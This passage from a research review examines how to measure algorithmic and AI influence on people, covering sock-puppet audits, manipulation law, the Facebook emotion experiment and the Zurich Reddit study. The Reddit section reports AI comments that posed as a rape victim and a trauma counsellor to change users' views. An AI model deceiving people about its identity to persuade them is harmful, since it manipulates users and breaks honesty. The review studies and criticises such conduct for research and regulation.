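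The field test measures the capacity to influence people. The extension shuffled results without optimizing for any goal, so the experiment can't show that an algorithm learned to use that capacity. Clicks also don't show that people changed their beliefs. Hardt and colleagues likewise distinguish power from harm, and suggest using the measure to decide which markets to investigate more closely.

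### Audits with automated accounts

An audit with automated accounts, often called sock puppets, can show how an algorithm treats different users. The simplest accounts follow a script. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used bots that opened YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four. They recorded about 20 recommendations at each step across more than 12,000 sessions. The bots had no viewing history, so they measured what YouTube recommends by default. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions several similar audits, including one by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara with 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US election.

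If a scripted conservative account and a scripted liberal one see different posts, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm is responding to their profiles or to what they clicked. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated these two effects by having GPT-4o operate the accounts. They wrote 14 personas from census and survey data and gave each one 80 accounts on X. For every post, GPT-4o picked the persona's response, which could be to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

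Within each persona, the instructions stayed the same, but some accounts showed X a different age, gender or location. The quantity of interest was

Δ = E[Y | profile 1, same behaviour rule] − E[Y | profile 0, same behaviour rule]

where Y might be the share of posts that were toxic. This is an experiment on the algorithm, with the simulated user held constant.

The 1,120 accounts ran for 24 days from election day in November 2024 and received over 200,000 posts. X's algorithmic feed showed more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than its chronological one. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it reduced such content for right-leaning personas. Unlike the chronological feed, the algorithmic one includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

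Changing the age, gender or location made almost no difference on average. For individual personas, about twice as many effects were significant as chance alone would produce. That suggests the algorithm responds to these details in some cases, but it also implies that about half of the significant effects are flukes, and we can't identify which ones from the audit.

Such audits provide good evidence of personalisation but no evidence of its effect on people. GPT-4o's opinions did not change, and an instruction to respond actively to at least one post in five may have made it more active than many real users. Researchers could estimate the effect on people by multiplying the number of extra hostile posts found in an audit by the effect of each post measured in an experiment on people. But this assumes that the posts in the experiment affect people as much as those the algorithm selects.

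Researchers could also use automated accounts to test whether a feed is closed-loop. They would give two accounts the same history, change a single response in one of them and compare what the feed showed each account next. A difference would show that the feed reacts to the user, but not that it does so in order to change the user.

### Looking for an adversary in choice records

Another approach is to look for signs of steering in people's own choices. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted four-unit recurrent networks to choices in a two-option bandit task and a go/no-go task. They then looked for each network's fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which a network settles if the same event, such as choosing an option and getting nothing, keeps repeating.

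In the bandit task, the fixed point for one unrewarded option moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 with an adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option again, the probability rose from 44% to 75%, so people facing the adversary would tend to keep choosing an option that had stopped giving rewards.

The paper has two published abstracts, with different interpretations of the same numbers. One describes a change in the "entire" pattern of decision-making and offers what it calls the first deployable framework for detecting such manipulation. The other fits the numbers better. It reports that only specific parts changed and that the bandit fixed points following a reward did not shift significantly (p = 0.396).

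#### Can it predict who is susceptible?

George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline behaviour predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. If that correlation held for new people and both measures were normally distributed, selecting the 10% of people with the highest predicted susceptibility would find about 39% of the most susceptible 10%, compared with 10% if people were selected at random. That accuracy would be useful for research but a poor basis for decisions about individuals.

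The correlation may also be partly an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's baseline, people who start low have more room to rise, and random errors in the baseline produce the same pattern. Two unrelated measurements with equal spread give a correlation of −0.71 between the first measurement and the change. Under this definition, the paper's slope of −0.86 would mean that people who started one unit higher ended only 0.14 units higher on average, so baseline behaviour would barely predict where people ended up.

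#### Is it deployable?

The proposed audit would fit a small network to each user's records and flag any user whose network's fixed point drifts outside the natural range. Results from two laboratory tasks are weak evidence that the audit could be deployed.

Suitable data for fitting such networks is hard to get. Ji-An and colleagues found that the networks can perform well with a few hundred trials per person, as long as the fitting also uses data from other participants. But few people make hundreds of comparable purchases, and a shop's records don't show how rewarding each purchase was. The natural range is also hard to measure because it has to come from people whom no algorithm is steering, and a platform that personalises everything has no such users.

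Extrapolation error could also move a network's fixed point when the person hasn't changed, because the fixed point describes an endless run of identical events, which no dataset contains. A real change isn't necessarily harmful, since an algorithm that helps people form a good habit should move their fixed points too.

The audit would probably flag more users by mistake than correctly. Suppose it flags 80% of users who are being steered and 5% of those who aren't. If 1% of 100,000 users are being steered, it would flag 800 of them and 4,950 others, so only about 14% of the flagged users would actually be steered.

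A convincing test would fix the threshold in advance, recruit new people, and randomly assign them to an adversary, a helpful algorithm or an ordinary change in rewards. A score that identifies susceptible people before any manipulation begins would be as useful to a manipulator as to an auditor, so auditors should also consider who else would want the method.

### What the law and developers' thresholds require

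Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Article also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, subject to the same harm condition.

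Each condition calls for a different measurement. To identify the techniques used, an investigator can examine what the system said or did and test whether people were aware of it. To show impaired decision-making, the investigator could test whether people understood their options less well than a control group did. Showing that people made a decision they "would not otherwise have taken" requires the investigator to define "otherwise". For the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, the investigator needs separate results for the groups it protects.

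A court case could depend on which alternative the assistant is compared with. In the shopping experiment by Sabour and colleagues, at least (61.4 − 28.3)/61.4, or 54%, of the harmful switches made with the manipulative assistant would not have happened with the neutral one. A court might therefore conclude that the manipulative assistant more likely than not caused a particular buyer's decision. The different rates in the paper's abstract give a minimum of only 43%, which would leave the question open because it is below half.

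Harm is the hardest condition to measure, because experimenters cannot ethically cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues used small losses to indicate larger risks, and noted that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. To show significant harm, an investigator would have to argue that a system that can make people lose a bonus could also make them lose their savings, or look for people whom a deployed system has already harmed and find a suitable comparison group.

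In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when a model's capabilities call for extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its own framework in April 2025.

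"Additional" harm implies a comparison with what the same wrongdoer could do without the model, perhaps by hiring people or using an older system. In the British persuasion experiments of 2026, the AI moved opinion about 12.9 points more than no persuasion did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The smaller figure is closer to what the threshold requires, but it leaves out cost. A campaign can't hire a million elite debaters, so an evaluator would also have to estimate how many people each method could reach.

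Developers are more likely to run tests that don't involve people. Gausen says that the most common evaluations check whether a model refuses to manipulate, or have it talk to a simulated user. These tests are practical to run on every new model, but they measure only propensity, because a simulated user has no real beliefs to change. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, so a low score on an automated test is not enough to show that a model falls below the threshold. Showing this requires trials with people in each setting where the harm might occur, over more than one conversation if the danger comes from long use.

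## Why few studies test adaptive algorithms on people

Few published trials outside the laboratory test an algorithm that adapts to individuals. The trials of LinkedIn's notification policy and the salt-reduction app are exceptions, but a company ran the LinkedIn trial, and the app serves a goal its users share. The Meta and X experiments only changed what existing feeds showed people.

The nearest count comes from *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a review of randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. The reviewers used Elicit, an AI research tool, to screen 5,000 sources, and included 274 trials from 246 papers. Of these, 206 (75%) took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and 68 (25%) took place in real settings. The reviewers had to correct Elicit's entry for the setting in only six cases,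 which suggests that this split is fairly reliable. The figures don't show how many of the algorithms adapted to the person, so at most 68 of the trials tested adaptive algorithms in real settings.

Agudo and Matute call public research on AI's influence scarce compared with the huge amount that internet companies do privately. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes large experiments as routine at platforms and usually undisclosed. These are judgements, since nobody outside the companies can count unpublished experiments, but they are plausible because a company that wants to compare two versions of a feed already has the users, software and records.

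### Facebook's experiment on emotions

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes one such experiment, run on 689,003 Facebook users during one week of January 2012. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. For one group, Facebook left each positive post out of the News Feed with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID, and it did the same with negative posts for a second group. Each group had its own comparison group, for which Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

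When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and they used slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect had a Cohen's d of 0.02. The paper gives 0.001 for one of the smaller effects, but its test statistic implies about 0.01. The roughly 620,000 users who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so the 0.1-point fall amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people. People's words also don't reliably reflect their mood. Someone whose friends seem less cheerful may keep good news to themselves out of tact, without feeling any sadder.

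The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. They produced 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. A feed trained to keep people posting could therefore learn to favour cheerful posts without being trained to affect moods. The experiment involved no such learning, because Facebook chose which posts to hide at random, regardless of how people reacted.

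Detecting an effect of d = 0.02, as in the earlier election example, takes about 39,000 people per group. Few universities could recruit that many without a platform's help.

#### The dispute over consent

The paper said users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell University, where one researcher taught and another had studied, decided the study fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that users had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review.

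In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, stood by the decision to publish and noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. But he was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

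If Facebook had kept the results to itself, there would probably have been no dispute, even though the experiment would have affected the same users. A company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish.

### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there while posing as ordinary users.

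*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the anonymous team's unpublished summary, describes three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The team trained the third version on earlier comments that had earned deltas, so it was selected for its effect on people. For each post, the AI wrote 16 possible replies and another language model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

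According to the summary, 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, as did 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the third version. The figure for human commenters was 3%, so the team claimed that its AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

#### Why the findings are unreliable

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that people had since deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post when the AI's reply annoyed them, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. This alone might not explain the whole gap, because the rates would still be about 8%, 8% and 4% if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta and deletions were equally common for all three versions.

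A more basic flaw in the comparison with humans is that the human commenters were not randomly assigned to posts. The AI replied only to posts that passed a filter, typically about 15 minutes after they appeared, while a human comment might arrive after the poster had stopped reading. The team says its results held after adjusting for timing, but other differences could remain. A delta is also a public gesture, and the team did not later measure what the person believed.

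The AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the forum's moderators had released, and found that 43% claimed some personal identity. A human who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor might also earn more deltas, so the results don't show how much of the AI's success came from arguing well and how much came from lying about who it was.

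Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the released comments don't show which version wrote them. The comments also cover 1,515 discussion threads, about 450 more than the number given in the summary. Some forum members questioned whether the researchers could know that the other users were human.

Only the comparison between the three versions was randomised, and it gives little evidence that personal data helped. The 95% intervals for the personalised and generic versions overlap almost completely (13 to 25% and 12 to 23%). Training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, although that version also used a different mix of models.

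#### How Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

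According to the team's summary, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university says the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers broke the forum's ban on AI comments, and they falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent.

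According to the moderators, the university formally warned the lead researcher but said the risks were minimal and suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university told Swissinfo that this researcher had left before the study began and that it was therefore not responsible. The researchers first defended the study as too important to abandon over forum rules, then apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

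The researchers had argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. But Hackenburg and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent for their comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers, and still didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. Researchers can therefore get consent for a study while keeping some details secret. However, participants then know they are in an experiment, so the setting is no longer natural.

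Adaptive algorithms make consent harder. An ethics board can read a fixed set of messages in advance, but not a chatbot's replies to someone's objections. Checking each message as it appears is not enough if the checker has poor standards, as the invented identities show. Boards can more easily approve an algorithm with few possible actions, such as the one in the salt-reduction app. This may be one reason health apps supply some of the few field trials of adaptive algorithms.

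### What Article 40 allows

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access. Researchers can obtain data that is already public on a platform under paragraph 12, and "vetted researchers" can apply for non-public data under paragraph 4.

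Vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections, or the measures a platform takes against one. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides on applications, normally within 80 working days. The platform can ask for changes to an approved request, but its commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal.

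Access to non-public data became available on 29 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi had applied the day before, when the online portal opened, as they describe in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Romania's 2024 election had prompted them to request TikTok data on paid political content. In February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application because it failed five of seven criteria. The team had not adequately justified the data it wanted or shown that it could keep the data secure. It also failed to prove that its members were researchers, because some documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start.

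Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Enforcement has gone further on public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in a case that included researchers' access to such data (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of the duty to give researchers this access.

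The official guidance covers only access to data and doesn't let researchers change what users see. This seriously limits research on influence. If the data showed that people who saw more angry posts became angrier, the posts might have caused the change, or the algorithm might have shown them those posts because they were already becoming angry. Researchers might learn more by requesting the results of a platform's own randomised tests. These could provide causal evidence without a new experiment, if the regulator accepted that they concerned a systemic risk.

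### Working with a platform

Only a platform can retrain its own algorithm. To test whether rewarding engagement leads a feed to change its users' opinions, researchers would ideally train one version on engagement and another on a different reward, randomly assign users to each, and compare the groups' opinions after several months. A platform has the software and user records to do this, and enough users to detect small effects. Condom-Tibau and colleagues therefore rate platform-run experiments highly for control, realism and scale.

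The paper gives these experiments a low rating for independence because the platform's staff make every change and outside researchers depend on them for the data. Such partnerships are also rare. Besides Meta's 2020 project, the paper mentions work with Twitter on offensive posts and with Reddit on moderation tools.

A company can also decline to study the questions most likely to embarrass it. The published results might then all be accurate but give too favourable a picture overall. Giving academics the final say over a paper's text, as Meta did, doesn't solve this, because the company has already influenced which experiments take place.

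Joint research still seems worthwhile, since it is the only way to test a platform's training objective on its own users. But outsiders should help choose the questions, and the platform should disclose every other change it makes to the algorithm during the study. Meta's emergency measures in 2020 showed how much such changes can complicate the results.

### Working without one

Researchers without a partner can control only part of the process.

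| Method | What researchers control | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | The order or appearance of posts after the platform has selected them | How the platform selects posts, and how they affect people who won't install an extension |
| Paying users to change a setting | Which of the platform's existing options people use | Any algorithm the platform doesn't offer |
| Paid panel using a mock feed or chatbot | Nearly everything on the screen | Whether people would respond in the same way in daily life |
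| Automated accounts | What the simulated user does | Any effect on people |
| Fully simulated platform | Both the algorithm and its users | Whether real people react as the simulated ones do |

*Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of research methods, adds that platforms' terms of service limit audits that use automated accounts and that researchers often don't validate their simulations.

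A browser extension could order posts using a learning algorithm that adapts to each person's reactions, instead of a fixed rule like the one Piccardi and colleagues used. Researchers could then test an adaptive algorithm on consenting users of a real platform. However, the platform's own algorithm would also respond to the users' changed behaviour, so the researchers would be testing two adaptive systems at once. A change to the website could also break the extension during the study.

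Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services. A university could run a feed there, train it on its readers' responses and randomly assign volunteers to versions trained on different rewards, without needing the platform to approve each experiment. The main drawbacks are that Bluesky's users may differ from those of larger networks and volunteers could easily switch to another feed.

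Training a feed to change people's politics would be hard to justify even with volunteers. An ethics board might more readily approve a feed trained to help volunteers do something they have asked for, such as spend less time online. Such a study could show whether an algorithm can learn to change behaviour on a real platform, but people are probably easier to steer towards a goal they have chosen than towards one they would resist.
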